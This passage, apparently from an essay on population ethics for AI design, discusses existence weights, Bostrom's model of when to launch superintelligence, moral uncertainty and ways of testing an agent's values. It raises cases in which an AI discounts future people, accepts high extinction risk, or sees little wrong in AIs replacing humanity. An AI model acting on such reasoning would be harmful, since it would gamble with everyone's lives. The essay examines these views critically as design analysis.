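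It is much less clear that this would be enough for group B. Suppose that A's members, after full reflection, value a unit of welfare for B at half a unit for themselves. Giving B the resource is then worth 7.5 to them and keeping it is worth 10, so B gets nothing. They would give up the resource only if they valued B's welfare at more than two-thirds of their own. The commenters were right to tell Dai that living people care about their descendants, but B can't rely on them to care that much.

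It is also odd to make B's welfare depend on A's wishes at all. The essay *person moment affecting views* explores a parallel idea, on which each moment of a person's life counts as a separate being and can benefit only if its own preferences come true. Alice today may want Alice tomorrow to be a computer scientist, and it is good for Alice today if that happens. On this view, joy tomorrow is good only because somebody wanted it, not in itself. Similarly, if an AI counts B only through A's wishes, a happy childhood in B is good only because A wanted it.

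Arbital discusses a much worse possibility, in which 90% of people, even on reflection, endorse a world where they have rights themselves but may create artificial people and hurt them. The victims wouldn't exist when the AI consulted everyone. Arbital suggests using the considered wishes of the AI's builders to approve or reject the result. If the result is rejected, the AI repeats the exercise, leaving out the parts of people's wishes that would ignore everyone else if they had the power. It shuts down if that version fails too. A designer could more simply guarantee minimum protections to anyone the AI creates, whatever existing people want.

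Nobody knows how to compute humanity's considered wishes, and Arbital describes the proposal as far too difficult for a first attempt at advanced AI. For a system that plans a hospital or a town, giving full weight to everyone who will be born anyway is a much easier fix. The designer can then add a rule that the agent must give full weight to the people it creates when deciding how to treat them, even if it gave them less weight when deciding whether to create them.

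### Offering the agent a commitment

Testers can look for the fault by describing the choice between A and B as it stands in year 0, then letting the agent lock in A if it gives up 1 unit, then 2, 5 and 9. An agent whose rule will stay the same has no reason to give up even 1 unit, provided it expects to learn nothing new. If it does give up units, it is trying to overrule its later self. The most it will give up is 10 − 15w, so testers can also estimate its existence weight, w. An agent that stops at 7 units has a w of about 0.2.

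An agent might also pay because it expects theft or a change of owner. Testers can check this by making B's members alive in year 0 and offering to fix the outcome for either group. If the agent still pays, births aren't the explanation. Testers should also disguise the commitment as an early sale. They should then repeat the test with the town, because an agent that passes when B will be born anyway may fail when it decides whether to create them. With a language model, the commitment should be an action with a price in a simulated task, because the preferences it states may not guide what it does.

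An agent that has committed to a fixed date will refuse every offer and so seem to pass the test. Testers can detect this by setting the scenario in year 30, when both groups are alive, and asking who should get the resource. If the agent still chooses 10 units for A over 15 for B, it is probably using an outdated list of who exists.

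## A worked case: when to launch superintelligence

An agent with an existence weight of zero can be willing to gamble with everyone's life, even though no promise of a vast future population can tempt it. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when humanity should launch superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) if only the interests of people now alive count. For many starting assumptions, the answer is within a few years, even if the launch has a substantial chance of killing everybody.

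Critics of AI development often compare it to Russian roulette. Bostrom prefers to compare it to a dangerous operation for a heart patient, who might die in surgery but will certainly die without treatment. About 170,000 people die every day, and without some medical revolution nearly everyone now alive will be dead within a century.

### The 97% limit

In the simplest model, the choice is between launching now and never launching. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. (Life expectancy at birth is about 73 worldwide and the median age is a little over 30.) If the launch goes well, Bostrom assumes that new medicine will hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, which is about 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If the launch goes badly, everyone dies at once. With x as the probability of that, launching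 raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 1 − 40 ÷ 1,400 ≈ 97%.

The general version also allows for changes in how good life is:

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) ÷ (q₁ × m₀)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate without superintelligence and m₁ is the rate after a successful launch, while q₀ and q₁ are the quality of a year of life before and after. A constant death rate of m gives a life expectancy of 1 ÷ m, so m₀ is 1/40 and m₁ is 1/1,400. Each person can expect q₀ ÷ m₀ quality-adjusted years without a launch and (1 − x) × q₁ ÷ m₁ with one. Setting these equal and solving for x gives the limit.

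| Life expectancy after success | Life equally good | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

The bottom row covers a superintelligence that adds only 20 years to people's lives, perhaps because ageing proves too hard to stop. Even then, a launch with a 30% chance of killing all existing people would raise their life expectancy.

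The launch is more like R, the option with a 1% chance of saving 200,000 living people, than like L. Both the possible victims and the possible beneficiaries are already alive, so an existence weight would not discount either group's interests.

### How long to wait

Waiting gives researchers time to make the system safer, but people die in the meantime. Bostrom assumes that the risk falls by a constant fraction g each year, which corresponds to a continuous rate of r = −ln(1 − g). Rearranging his formula for the best delay shows that existing people do best if the launch happens when the risk has fallen to

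p* = (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r).

At that point, another day of safety work adds as much to life expectancy as another day of ordinary deaths takes away. If the risk falls by 10% a year, p* is about 18.6%. The optimal delay in the model is then eight months if the risk starts at 20% and a little over nine years if it starts at 50%, and in both cases the launch still has nearly a one in five chance of killing everyone.

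Faster safety progress justifies waiting for a safer system. p* is 3.4% when progress is 50% a year, but 69% when it is 1% a year, because waiting then adds so little safety that existing people are better off with an earlier launch, despite the risk.

Bostrom then makes the model more realistic in steps. He discounts future years of life by 3% a year, then makes life after the launch twice as good, and finally adds risk aversion. The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* give these best delays, with each column adding to the one before:

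| Starting risk and yearly fall | Years of life only | 3% discounting | Doubled quality | Risk aversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, falling by 50% | 6.8 months | 7.5 months | Launch now | 4.4 months |
| 20%, falling by 10% | 8.1 months | 2.6 years | Launch now | 1.1 years |
| 50%, falling by 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 50%, falling by 1% | Launch now | 29.1 years | Launch now | 4.4 years |
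| 80%, falling by 1% | 14.3 years | 75.8 years | 27.1 years | 31.7 years |
| 80%, not falling | Launch now | Never | Never | Never |

(For a risk of 95% falling by 1% a year, the paper prints 14.3 years in the first model, but its own formula gives about 31.)

Discounting has such a large effect because it shrinks the gain from a successful launch. At 3% a year, an expected 40 years of life are worth 1 ÷ (0.025 + 0.03), or about 18 years, and an expected 1,400 are worth only about 33. A successful launch is then less than twice as good as no launch, instead of 35 times as good. In the choice between now and never, the highest acceptable risk drops from 97% to 44%. Doubling the quality of life after a successful launch raises it to 72%, and adding risk aversion lowers it to 61%.

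Bostrom models risk aversion with the utility function x^(1−γ) ÷ (1−γ), where x is a person's total of discounted, quality-adjusted years. He sets γ at 0.26, a typical value from studies of how people trade off length of life. This implies only mild risk aversion. Someone with this utility function would refuse an even chance of doubling that total or dying at once, but would accept the gamble if the risk of death were 40%. Most people would probably want much better odds, and greater risk aversion would lengthen many of the delays.

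Progress may also speed up sharply once researchers have a finished system to test, then slow as they run out of easy improvements. Suppose such a system is five years away and the risk, now 50%, falls by 10% a year until then. Once the system is finished, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months and 25% a year for another year, before progress slows again. The best plan is to pause for 1.3 years after the system is finished, by which time the risk is about 15%.

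If the risk is 20% today and someone can also speed up development, the best plan in the model is to finish the system as early as possible, pause for the same 1.3 years, and launch 3.7 years before the system would otherwise have existed. Bostrom's slogan for this is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". When safety tests can reveal how dangerous the system is, he recommends launching early if it keeps passing and waiting longer if it keeps failing, rather than fixing a date in advance.

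### Old people, sick people and children

These delays are averages over people with very different interests. If each person's death rate is constant, as in the model, and the risk falls by 10% a year, p* is 54% for someone with eight years left and 11% for a child with 70 years left. If the risk starts at 20%, the older person should want to launch immediately, while the child should want to wait more than five years. If it starts at 50%, the older person should still want to launch immediately, but the child's best delay is about 14 years.

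Bostrom makes the same point about people who are ill, poor or miserable. They have less to lose if the launch fails, and many of them can't wait for a safer one. He argues that a policy giving priority to the worst off should therefore favour earlier dates than one that weights everyone's interests equally.

That depends on who counts as worst off. On what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, dying before about 70 is a misfortune, but living well beyond it adds little. Old people then have little to gain from a launch and children have a great deal to lose, so the best date moves later. Bostrom thinks people who hold this view confuse age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it now. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

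Bostrom's argument about old age is persuasive, but neither it nor the rule "count only existing people" settles how to weigh a grandmother's last chance against her grandson's next 70 years. An AI system that used the average would in effect expose the grandson to a risk for his grandmother's sake.

In the simplest version of this model, the agent's plan stays consistent over time even as people are born and die. The agent plans to launch when the risk reaches p*, and p* depends on the average death rate of the people it counts. If newcomers keep that average at about one in 40, the agent will have the same plan next year as it does this year. But Bostrom mentions a possibility in which the people who control the launch are always young and healthy enough to want another few decades, and each new group postpones it again.

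### Counting future people in the same choice

Bostrom leaves a full impersonal analysis for later work, but he cites his 2003 article "Astronomical Waste", which showed that, on an impersonal view, even a very long delay can be best if it lowers the risk of extinction.

Thornley's Good Future, with ten billion people per century for a billion years, shows how large the difference is. Suppose the choice is between launching now with a 20% risk and launching later with a 19% risk. An agent on the total view is indifferent when

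0.80 × 1,000,000,000 = 0.81 × (1,000,000,000 − d),

where d is the delay in years. The answer is about 12 million years, even if the years spent waiting are worth nothing. For existing people, the same percentage point is worth 14 years of life expectancy each, and a year's delay costs about 27, so it justifies a delay of about six months.

The total view can favor such a long wait partly because the deaths that concern Bostrom barely affect total wellbeing. If Earth always supports the same number of people, someone else is born in place of each person who dies during the wait.

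Other dangers make it less patient. If humanity also faces a yearly risk b of extinction from war, disease and so on, and superintelligence would remove that risk, the best moment to launch is when the AI risk has fallen to b ÷ (b + r). For a risk that starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year:

| Who counts | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Existing people only | 8 months | 18.6% |
| Everyone, with a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction from other causes | 29 years | 0.9% |
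| Everyone, with no other risk and a billion years ahead | 160 years | About 1 in 100 million |

The last row is unrealistic because nobody should expect safety research to keep improving at 10% a year for 160 years. In the middle row, which is more informative, launching is still the better choice with nearly a 1% chance of ending humanity. If the AI risk fell by only 2% a year, the acceptable chance would be almost 5%. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) similarly concludes that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity.

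Binder adds that actors who value their own survival should accept even more risk. He warns that spreading safety techniques may therefore not always reduce the danger. For instance, a technique that cuts the risk from 30% to 15% could lead a selfish developer to launch when waiting would have been better for humanity.

As with L, a small existence weight doesn't produce a compromise. Even if everyone alive today gained 1,400 years, the Good Future would outweigh that gain unless w were below about one in 600,000.

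### What the 97% figure means

Bostrom says in a footnote that the risk figure could also stand for the expected share of humanity that the launch kills, and one reader based an objection on this. A treatment that was certain to kill 97% of people and give the other 3% another 1,400 years each would raise average life expectancy from 40 years to 42. Under the simple model it should be given, yet almost everyone would call that monstrous.

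The reader then argued that a 97% chance of killing everyone is even worse, because the treatment would leave survivors who could have children and continue humanity, while a failed launch would leave nobody. So anyone who rejects the treatment and cares even slightly about future generations should reject the launch too.

Bostrom replied that the model shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, not that a 97% risk is acceptable, and that his later models include some of what it leaves out. That is a fair reply, but the best launch times in those models also carry high risks. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, existing people's life expectancy is highest with a launch about nine years from now, when the risk is still 32%.

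He also replies that killing a random 97% of people may be different from allowing technology to advance, and that it would leave the survivors and the dead with terribly unequal lives, whereas a launch would give everyone the same fate. The inequality is a real difference, as in Myerson's example of Ann and Bob. The distinction between killing and allowing helps less, because a company that launches a system it believes has a 32% chance of killing everyone is doing more than allowing something to happen. The right not to be killed, which seemed the best protection against replacement, would presumably cover a risk that large, at least for people who haven't agreed to it.

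In the model, death is also the worst result of a launch. Some readers feared that a few people would control the AI and use it to dominate everyone else, perhaps for centuries. Suppose the risk of universal death is 50%, and there is also a chance of a 1,400-year life as bad as an ordinary life is good. Launching then lowers expected welfare if that chance exceeds about 24%.

A milder worry is that only rich people would get the treatment, so most people would be risking their lives to extend someone else's. If it reached one person in ten and the others lived their usual 40 years, average life expectancy after a success would be 176 years, and the limit would drop from 97% to 77%.

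### Children, descendants and public policy

In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader pointed out that existing people also want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and that a count of quality-adjusted years leaves these wishes out. Bostrom agreed that people have such wishes. He thinks concern for children and grandchildren favours a later launch, but concern for parents and grandparents favours an earlier one, so these effects may roughly cancel out. He said the wish for humanity to survive belongs in a separate analysis of extinction risk, which he has yet to write.

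The cancelling applies only to relatives who are already alive. A woman of 30 may hope for grandchildren in 2070, and nothing offsets that hope, because any relatives not yet born will be younger than she is.

Even a modest concern of this kind can justify a much longer delay. Suppose again that the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year. Existing people's life expectancy peaks at about 1,121 years with a delay of eight months. If they would each give up a tenth of that for the sake of humanity's future, they could wait almost 11 years, and the risk at launch would drop from 18.6% to 6.4%. Life expectancy changes so slowly near its peak that they can gain a lot of safety by giving up relatively little of it.

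An AI system that serves the wishes of existing people may give very different advice from one that maximises their years of life, though both have an existence weight of zero. A designer who chooses to maximise years of life because people seem to care mostly about the living leaves out the part of people's concern that matters most to the launch decision.

Another reader objected to the whole premise, comparing it to the outlook of someone who would kill any number of people to avoid dying. That comparison is unfair, because the model counts every living person equally, including those with the most to lose. The same reader made a better argument by imagining earlier generations using the model. If an alchemist in 1700 had offered an elixir with a 4% chance of giving everyone 1,400 years of life and a 96% chance of poisoning them all, then under the model, taking it would have been justified.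 Had people taken it, probably none of us would be here.

Bostrom said he would not defend the premise as correct, all things considered. He sees it as one part of a more plausible, complicated view, and thinks it's worth working out what each part implies. He also argued that governments act more as if they were serving their current citizens than everyone who might ever live. Critics cited climate policy and nuclear waste sites built to last for centuries as counterexamples. Governments plainly give future people some weight, but much less than equal weight, so their behavior supports neither extreme. It is also weak evidence about how an AI system ought to choose.

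### Whether AI successors would count

Some advocates of faster development argue that the usual case for delay isn't impartial either. People who make that case liken an AI catastrophe to an asteroid strike that ends all complex life. But AIs that killed or displaced humanity might go on to build a huge civilisation of their own. If they were conscious and had good lives, a utilitarian who counted everyone equally would have to count them too. On this argument, people who still think the loss would be astronomical are giving special weight to the human species.

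The catastrophe would still kill eight billion people, which matters on every view in this debate. The argument concerns only the enormous additional loss that makes such a long delay worthwhile on the total view.

Let v be the value of the AIs' future as a fraction of the value of ours. Avoiding the catastrophe saves only 1 − v of the future's value. If v is 0.9, reducing the risk by one percentage point still justifies a delay of more than a million years, down from about 12 million. The justified delay shrinks to ten years only if v is within about one part in a million of 1. A rough similarity between the two futures therefore doesn't weaken the case for delay very much.

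Complete ignorance about v, the value of an AI civilisation relative to ours, might remove the impartial case for delay. The advocates say we have no good reason to expect an AI civilisation to be worse than ours rather than better. If v is as likely to be 1.5 as 0.5, then 1 − v averages zero, and there is no impartial case for or against delay. Their opponents answer that AIs probably wouldn't care about the things that make our lives good, and that nobody knows whether they would be conscious. An unconscious civilisation would have a v of zero. If there is a 10% chance of that, and v is otherwise 1, a delay of more than a million years is again justified on impartial grounds. Waiting would also give people time to find out whether AIs would be conscious.

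A designer who adopts the total view has to decide whether "hypothetical people" includes hypothetical AIs. An AI that includes them might see little wrong with being one of the AIs that replace existing people.

### Spending on safety without delay

Counting only existing people makes an agent reluctant to wait, but it can still justify heavy spending on safety. Suppose a project would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by one in 10,000. With eight billion people alive, that saves an expected 800,000 lives. At the $4,500 that Thornley's donor would pay to save a child from malaria, the project is worth $3.6 billion. At $1 million a life, a country of 340 million people could justify spending $34 billion on it to protect its own residents alone.

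The project is worth even more if it makes a successful launch more likely, because each person it saves would then gain 1,400 years of life instead of 40. The same cut in risk would protect 35 times as many years of life.

Thornley's donation to the Nuclear Threat Initiative changed the probability of survival by only 10⁻¹⁶. A large government programme might change it a trillion times as much, in which case the benefits to existing people alone would outweigh its costs. The two views disagree most when making superintelligence safe takes time, because only existing people can die during the wait and lose their one chance of a much longer life.

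Risk aversion also matters. Bostrom describes a 2024 study by the economist Charles Jones, in which a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The best choice depends heavily on how quickly the value of extra wealth falls as people get richer, and the planner tolerates much more risk if the AI also lowers death rates. People who are already comfortable have little reason to risk their lives to become richer, but they may well do so for a chance to live longer.

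### How sure the 1,400 years are

The benefits in Bostrom's model all go to people alive today, but they are still highly speculative. Nobody has stopped human ageing, and Bostrom gets the figure of 1,400 years by assuming that a superintelligence will. He calls the figure conservative because it leaves out any reduction in accidents and the possibility of uploading minds, but it could be much too high if ageing has many causes that are hard to treat.

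Some people may also gain long lives without superintelligence. Bostrom's example is a forecast that ordinary medicine will reduce age-related decline by 90% within five years. Waiting 50 years for a safer launch could then make sense, since most people now alive would live to see it. Several readers complained that he works out what would follow from such a breakthrough without estimating how likely it is.

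An agent that takes these doubts seriously should average over the possible results of a successful launch. The table shows the highest acceptable risk in the choice between now and never, with life after the launch no better than life today:

| Life expectancy after a successful launch | No discounting | 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years for certain | 97% | 44% |
| 60 years for certain | 33% | 15% |
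| 10% chance of 1,400 years, otherwise 60 | 79% | 19% |
| 1% chance of a million years, otherwise 60 | 99.6% | 16% |

Without discounting, a 1% chance of living a million years justifies more risk than a guaranteed 1,400 years. A forecaster can therefore push the limit on acceptable risk as close to 100% as they like by predicting a longer life. Pascal's mugging thus arises again, even when only people who already exist benefit.

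Discounting at 3% prevents this, since even an endless life is then worth only about 33 years. It also means a year of life a century from now counts a twentieth as much as a year today, even for a child who will still be alive then.

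## Setting the weight when people and moral theories disagree

A designer who can't decide between counting only existing people and counting hypothetical people too could have the system learn its existence weight from what the public says or chooses, much as a chatbot learns which answers people like. People do seem to value new lives, but it is hard to turn what they say into a number, and their answers change with the wording of the question.

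### What people think about adding lives

*Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine experiments, with 5,776 participants, on how members of the public judge populations. In one experiment, 157 Americans imagined a world of a million people whose lives were exactly neutral on a scale from −100 (the worst suffering imaginable) to +100 (the greatest bliss). They rated how adding one person would change that world, from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), with 4 meaning no difference. Their average rating was 5.06 for adding a person at +100 and 3.08 for adding a person at −100. Those averages are 1.07 and 0.75 standard deviations from the midpoint, which are large effects for a survey.

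These participants were not neutral about making happy people, as Narveson's slogan says we are. They didn't accept the Asymmetry either, since the happy person raised the rating about as much as the unhappy one lowered it. A second experiment, with 369 people, gave the same result for two very different starting points:

| Starting world | Adding a blissful person | Adding a miserable person |
|---|---|---|
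| Empty | 5.64 | 2.38 |
| Ten billion neutral people | 4.74 | 3.14 |

Philosophers often defend person-affecting views by saying that neutrality is intuitive, and these ratings weaken that defence. They suggest that w is above zero for the average participant, but they can't show how far above, because nobody had to give anything up for the extra person. Someone can believe that 2,000 more happy people would improve the world and still choose S over F. Caviola and colleagues similarly note that a person may judge one state of the world better than another without thinking that anyone should bring it about.

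Other answers are harder to fit into a single rule. When 474 participants judged a whole population at once, with happiness comparable to falling in love and suffering comparable to torture, they wanted about 75% of people to be happy before they thought the world better than nothing. Another 278 participants considered mild feelings of exactly equal intensity and still required about 61% on average, although the most common answer was 51%. So people gave suffering extra weight when they judged a population, but not when they judged a newcomer.

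People's judgements about population size are also puzzling. In an experiment with 789 people, those who compared happy civilisations preferred 10,000 inhabitants to 1,000, but slightly preferred one billion to ten billion, even though the researchers had told them there was no shortage of resources or room. Taken literally, this second preference would make L more attractive if it promised a tenth as many lives. Participants who considered unhappy civilisations gave a median ideal size of 100, though zero would seem the obvious answer.

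In later experiments, participants even preferred to add suffering people to a miserable world if this raised average welfare. Prompting them to reflect strengthened their preference for better total welfare. A system that learns from quick answers would therefore learn a different rule from one that learns from considered answers, and the designer would have to choose between them.

Even a clear and stable majority wouldn't settle what is right, because a majority can be wrong. The survey also leaves out the 2,000 people in F, who have a stake in the result but can't take part.

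### Victims we can picture

Perhaps people favour existing people only because they can picture them. In 2007 Small, Loewenstein and Slovic reported that donors gave more to a victim they could identify than to victims described by statistics. If that effect were strong, a low existence weight might reflect little more than the difficulty of imagining hypothetical people.

The evidence for the effect has since become much weaker. A 2016 meta-analysis by Lee and Feeley combined 41 effects from 22 experiments and found a correlation of only 0.05, which explains 0.25% of the variation in people's responses. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a database of replications, records that Maier and colleagues tried to repeat the original finding in 2024 and failed. Identifying the victim explained essentially none of the variation, and the upper end of the 95% confidence interval was 0.3%.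 *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* reports experiments in which a picture of a child stirred people's emotions but didn't make them willing to donate more. In one of the experiments, a personal letter from parents to their child did worse than a plain description of a hospital's work.

This research can't measure w, because all the victims in it were supposed to exist already, but it does make the debunking story less plausible. It also means that a hospital system that favours named patients over the unknown person who will next need the antivenom can't be excused on the grounds that people do the same, because they don't reliably do so.

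### Weights that nobody chose

GPT-4o's exchange rate between American and Japanese lives suggests that a trained model can acquire a weight that nobody chose. Mazeika and colleagues therefore think it is risky to delay deciding which values an AI should have. They call working out a model's values from its choices *utility analysis*, and changing those values *utility control*. They doubt that adjusting outward behaviour will be enough once AI systems act more independently.

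Their method of forced choices could measure the existence weight, w. Testers would ask a model to choose between saving 1,000 existing people and creating n new ones, and raise n until the model picked each option half the time. If that happened at n = 5,000, w would be 0.2. If w were fixed, the model would be evenly split between saving 10,000 people and creating 50,000. If an even split required far more new people, the model would be behaving as if the value of new lives had a cap. As with the offer of a commitment, testers should also put the choice into a simulated task.

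Written principles can leave the weight just as unspecified. An instruction to "give appropriate consideration to future generations" is compatible with w = 0.01, which ranks S above L, and with w = 1, which ranks L above S. A developer who prefers judgement to formulas could still publish a few worked cases like this one, so that people can see what "appropriate" means and object to it.

### Treating confidence as a weight

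Designers may be as divided as the public. Someone who has read the arguments on both sides could reasonably end up 90% confident that only existing people count and 10% confident in the total view. This is *moral uncertainty*, or being unsure which moral view is correct rather than what will happen.

The simplest response is to act on the most likely view. Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, call this approach "My Favourite Theory" and find serious faults in it. An agent whose favourite view has a probability of only 10% might do something that it is 90% sure is much worse than the alternative. The result also depends on how the agent divides up the views. If it gives the total view 40% and person-affecting views, counted as one, 60%, it acts on the person-affecting view. If it instead counts them as two views, presentism and necessitarianism, at 30%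 each, it acts on the total view, even though its beliefs haven't changed.

Greaves and Ord find it more plausible to treat moral uncertainty like any other kind. The agent multiplies the value that each view gives an option by its *credence* in that view, meaning how probable it thinks the view is, and adds up the results. They call the sum *expected moral value*. If both views agree on the value of saving an existing person, a credence of 10% in the total view gives

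0.1 × (E + H) + 0.9 × E = E + 0.1H.

This is the constant multiplier again, with w = 0.1. S scores 1,000 and L scores 0.1 × 10,000 = 1,000, so they tie. R scores 2,000 and beats both.

A designer who is sure that new lives matter a tenth as much as existing ones will therefore build the same agent as one who thinks there is a 10% chance that they matter equally. But the two designers should respond differently to new arguments. A convincing reply to Thornley's fission cases, for instance, should lead the second designer to lower w, while the first may see no reason to change it.

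### How the total view takes over

Giving the total view 10% credence has the same weakness as a multiplier of 0.1, because L still overtakes S once its payoff in lives is large enough. Greaves and Ord prove that, in the cases they study, the ranking by expected moral value eventually matches the total view's ranking as the number of possible people grows, however little credence the total view has. They say that the total view "overpowers" its rivals.

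They also use realistic numbers to estimate whether this would happen. Suppose humanity can expect to last another million years, with seven billion people per century. The present generation could give up 0.1% of its lifetime welfare to lower the chance of imminent extinction by one in 100,000.

- The sacrifice costs 0.001 × 7 billion = 7 million lives' worth of welfare.
- It adds 10,000 centuries × 7 billion ÷ 100,000 = 700 million expected lives.

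The total view favours the sacrifice by 693 million, 99 times the margin by which a person-affecting view opposes it. The total view therefore decides the outcome even if the designer has only about 1% as much credence in it as in the person-affecting view.

Settling other planets makes the imbalance far greater. Greaves and Ord imagine 100,000 settlements, each lasting 200,000 years with a tenth of Earth's population and half its quality of life. If people on Earth have to give up 10% of their quality of life for a century, the total view's stake is about 100 million times as large as the other side's. With only ten settlements lasting 1,000 years each, it is still about 49 times as large.

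The total view can also overpower the average view, for a different reason. Suppose an agent has 1% credence in the total view and 99% in the average view, and that one point of average welfare counts as much as one point of total welfare. The agent can add a person with welfare 20 to a world where everyone has 80. In a world of ten people, this lowers the average by about 5.5 points, so the agent declines. In a world of eight billion, the average barely changes but the total still rises by 20, so the agent adds the person. The agent's choice changes at a population of about 300. This reverses the common intuition that such an addition improves a small population and makes a large one worse.

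If the agent also has some credence in a view with a positive critical level, the takeover needn't favour more people. An agent with 40% credence in the total view and 10% in a critical level of 60 values new lives as if it had 50% credence in a critical level of 12. New lives at a welfare of 10 then count as losses, and with enough of them the agent will oppose a large future as firmly as it would otherwise have supported one.

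Greaves and Ord admit that many readers will take all this as a reason to reject expected moral value. Nobody should set cats on fire because of a minuscule credence that doing so is wonderful. But people sensibly insure their homes against fires that have less than a 1% chance of happening. Greaves and Ord think the extinction and settlement cases are more like insurance, since an honest inquirer should probably have at least 1% credence in the total view. They are more sympathetic to the objection where expected moral value leads to something close to the Repugnant Conclusion, because any credence above zero in the total view is enough to produce that result.

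Option L is closer to the mugging than to the insurance, because it does good only if it succeeds and new lives matter. For an agent with 10% credence in the total view, the chance of both is one in ten million. If the agent uses tail discounting, it should discount based on this combined probability.

The result also doesn't cover some person-affecting views. Greaves and Ord exclude theories that rank outcomes in a cycle, or on which some outcomes can't be compared, because they don't know how to average these theories with the rest. That rules out Thomas's hard views, which give a cyclic ranking of the three outcomes for Adam, Eve and Cain.

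### Two views on one scale

Calculating expected moral value requires a common scale for the two views, and it isn't obvious that one exists. Greaves and Ord compare four people with an average welfare of 50 and sixteen people with an average of 25. The first group is better by 25 on the average view, and the second is better by 200 on the total view. An agent with equal credence in both views would therefore choose the second group. But multiplying all the average view's scores by a million would leave its rankings unchanged and lead the agent to choose the first group. Some philosophers conclude that comparing scores across moral views is meaningless.

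The total view and a view that counts only existing people agree on how much it matters to save a living person and disagree only about who else counts. A natural way to compare them is therefore to give saving a living person the same value under both, as in the calculation above.

A different approach gives every view an equal say. The agent scores each view's best available option at 1 and its worst at 0. With 40% credence in the total view, the four options come out like this:

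| Option | Existing people only | Total view | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 1 | 0.11 | 0.64 |
| L | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |
| S | 0.5 | 0 | 0.30 |
| F | 0 | 0.11 | 0.04 |

Promising more lives no longer helps L, because its score can't rise above 1. But removing one option can now change how the others rank. If R becomes unavailable, S becomes the best option for existing people, so its combined score rises to 0.6 and it overtakes L, even though nothing about S or L has changed. The agent could avoid this by fixing the scale over all possible options instead of those on offer, but nobody can say precisely what all the possible options are, and for theories with no upper limit on value, there may be no best one. Some philosophers prefer to equalise the variance of each view's scores instead of their range. Greaves and Ord report that the total view can still dominate the decision on some versions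 of this approach, though much less easily.

A third possibility is that each moral view has a built-in scale. The total view would then have an ordinary version and a "hysterical" one that treats everything as a million times more important. An agent with even a one-in-a-million credence in the hysterical version would give it as much influence as a view it was certain of. The agent could sensibly give such versions much less credence, but a stranger arguing with it about ethics could then keep raising the factor, just as Yudkowsky's stranger kept adding arrows.

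### Votes and bargains

A *moral parliament* doesn't need a common scale. Each view gets seats in proportion to the agent's credence in it, and the agent does whatever the parliament decides. If the view that only existing people count has 90 seats and the total view has 10, the majority picks S over L however many lives L offers. The total view never wins a vote, so the agent makes the same choices as under My Favourite Theory.

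Suppose instead that each side wins a vote with a probability equal to its share of the seats. Both sides then have reason to trade. Say the parliament must choose between S and L, and also between saving one more existing person and adding 100,000 expected new lives. Without a deal, the larger side has a 10% chance of losing each vote, for an average loss of about 100 lives by its own count. The smaller side has a 90% chance of losing each, for an average loss of about 98,000 by its own count. If they agree that the larger side decides the first vote and the smaller side decides the second, the larger side loses one life and the smaller side loses 9,000. Both do much better, and neither has to compare its scale with the other's.

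Formal bargaining theory handles a single choice in a similar way. In John Nash's solution, the parties pick the outcome that maximises the product of their gains over what happens if they can't agree. Suppose that without agreement the agent does nothing, and let q be the probability that it picks L instead of S. If M is the number of new lives that L adds on average, and each view's influence matches its credence, the agent maximises

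[1,000 × (1 − q)]^0.9 × [1,000 × (1 − q) + M × q]^0.1.

At M = 10,000, the figure for L, the best probability q of choosing L is exactly zero, so the agent picks S. With ten times as many lives, it gives L a 9% chance, and q never rises above 10% even for 10¹⁷ lives. This is similar to dividing a budget between two utility functions, except that the agent divides the probability because it can't divide the choice. The drawback is that about one time in ten, the agent would leave 1,000 people to die for a long shot, even though most of its credence is against doing so.

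Bargains also depend on their starting point. If the larger side could impose S whenever talks failed, the smaller side would have nothing to offer on this vote. Parliaments similarly depend on the agenda, since the two sides need a second vote to trade. Eckersley objects more fundamentally that parliaments, like other ways of combining theories, contain a version of the exchange-rate problem. Somebody has to choose the 90–10 split. If the parliament's verdicts form a complete ranking of populations, Arrhenius's theorem applies to that ranking too.

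### An agent that can be torn

Eckersley would rather give up the complete ranking. A cycle he takes from Arrhenius shows why. With numbers added, it compares four worlds:

- **A** has 1,000 people with a welfare of 90.
- **B** has those 1,000 people at 91, and a million others at 1.
- **C** has 1,001,000 people at 2.
- **D** has 1,001,000 people at 3.

B seems at least as good as A, because everyone in A gains and the newcomers have lives worth living. C seems at least as good as B, because it replaces extreme inequality with equality and has more total wellbeing. D is better than C for everybody. But A seems at least as good as D, because life is wonderful in A and barely worth living in D. No utility function is consistent with all four judgements.

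A *partial order* can avoid contradicting any of them because, besides better, worse and equal, it allows the verdict that the agent can't compare two options. Eckersley proves that at least two of the comparisons in a cycle must have this verdict. If A and D were the only pair the agent couldn't compare, the other three comparisons would imply that D is better than A, so the agent could compare them.

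His second proposal keeps complete rankings but makes the agent unsure which is correct. Every complete ranking violates at least one of the four judgements, so their individual probabilities of being violated add up to at least 1. At least one judgement therefore has at least a 25% chance of being violated. For a cycle with n steps, this minimum is 1/n.

Suppose the agent prefers one of the four test options to another only if at least one of the two views favours it and neither opposes it. Then R beats S and F, and L beats F. The agent is torn between S and L, between R and L, and between S and F.

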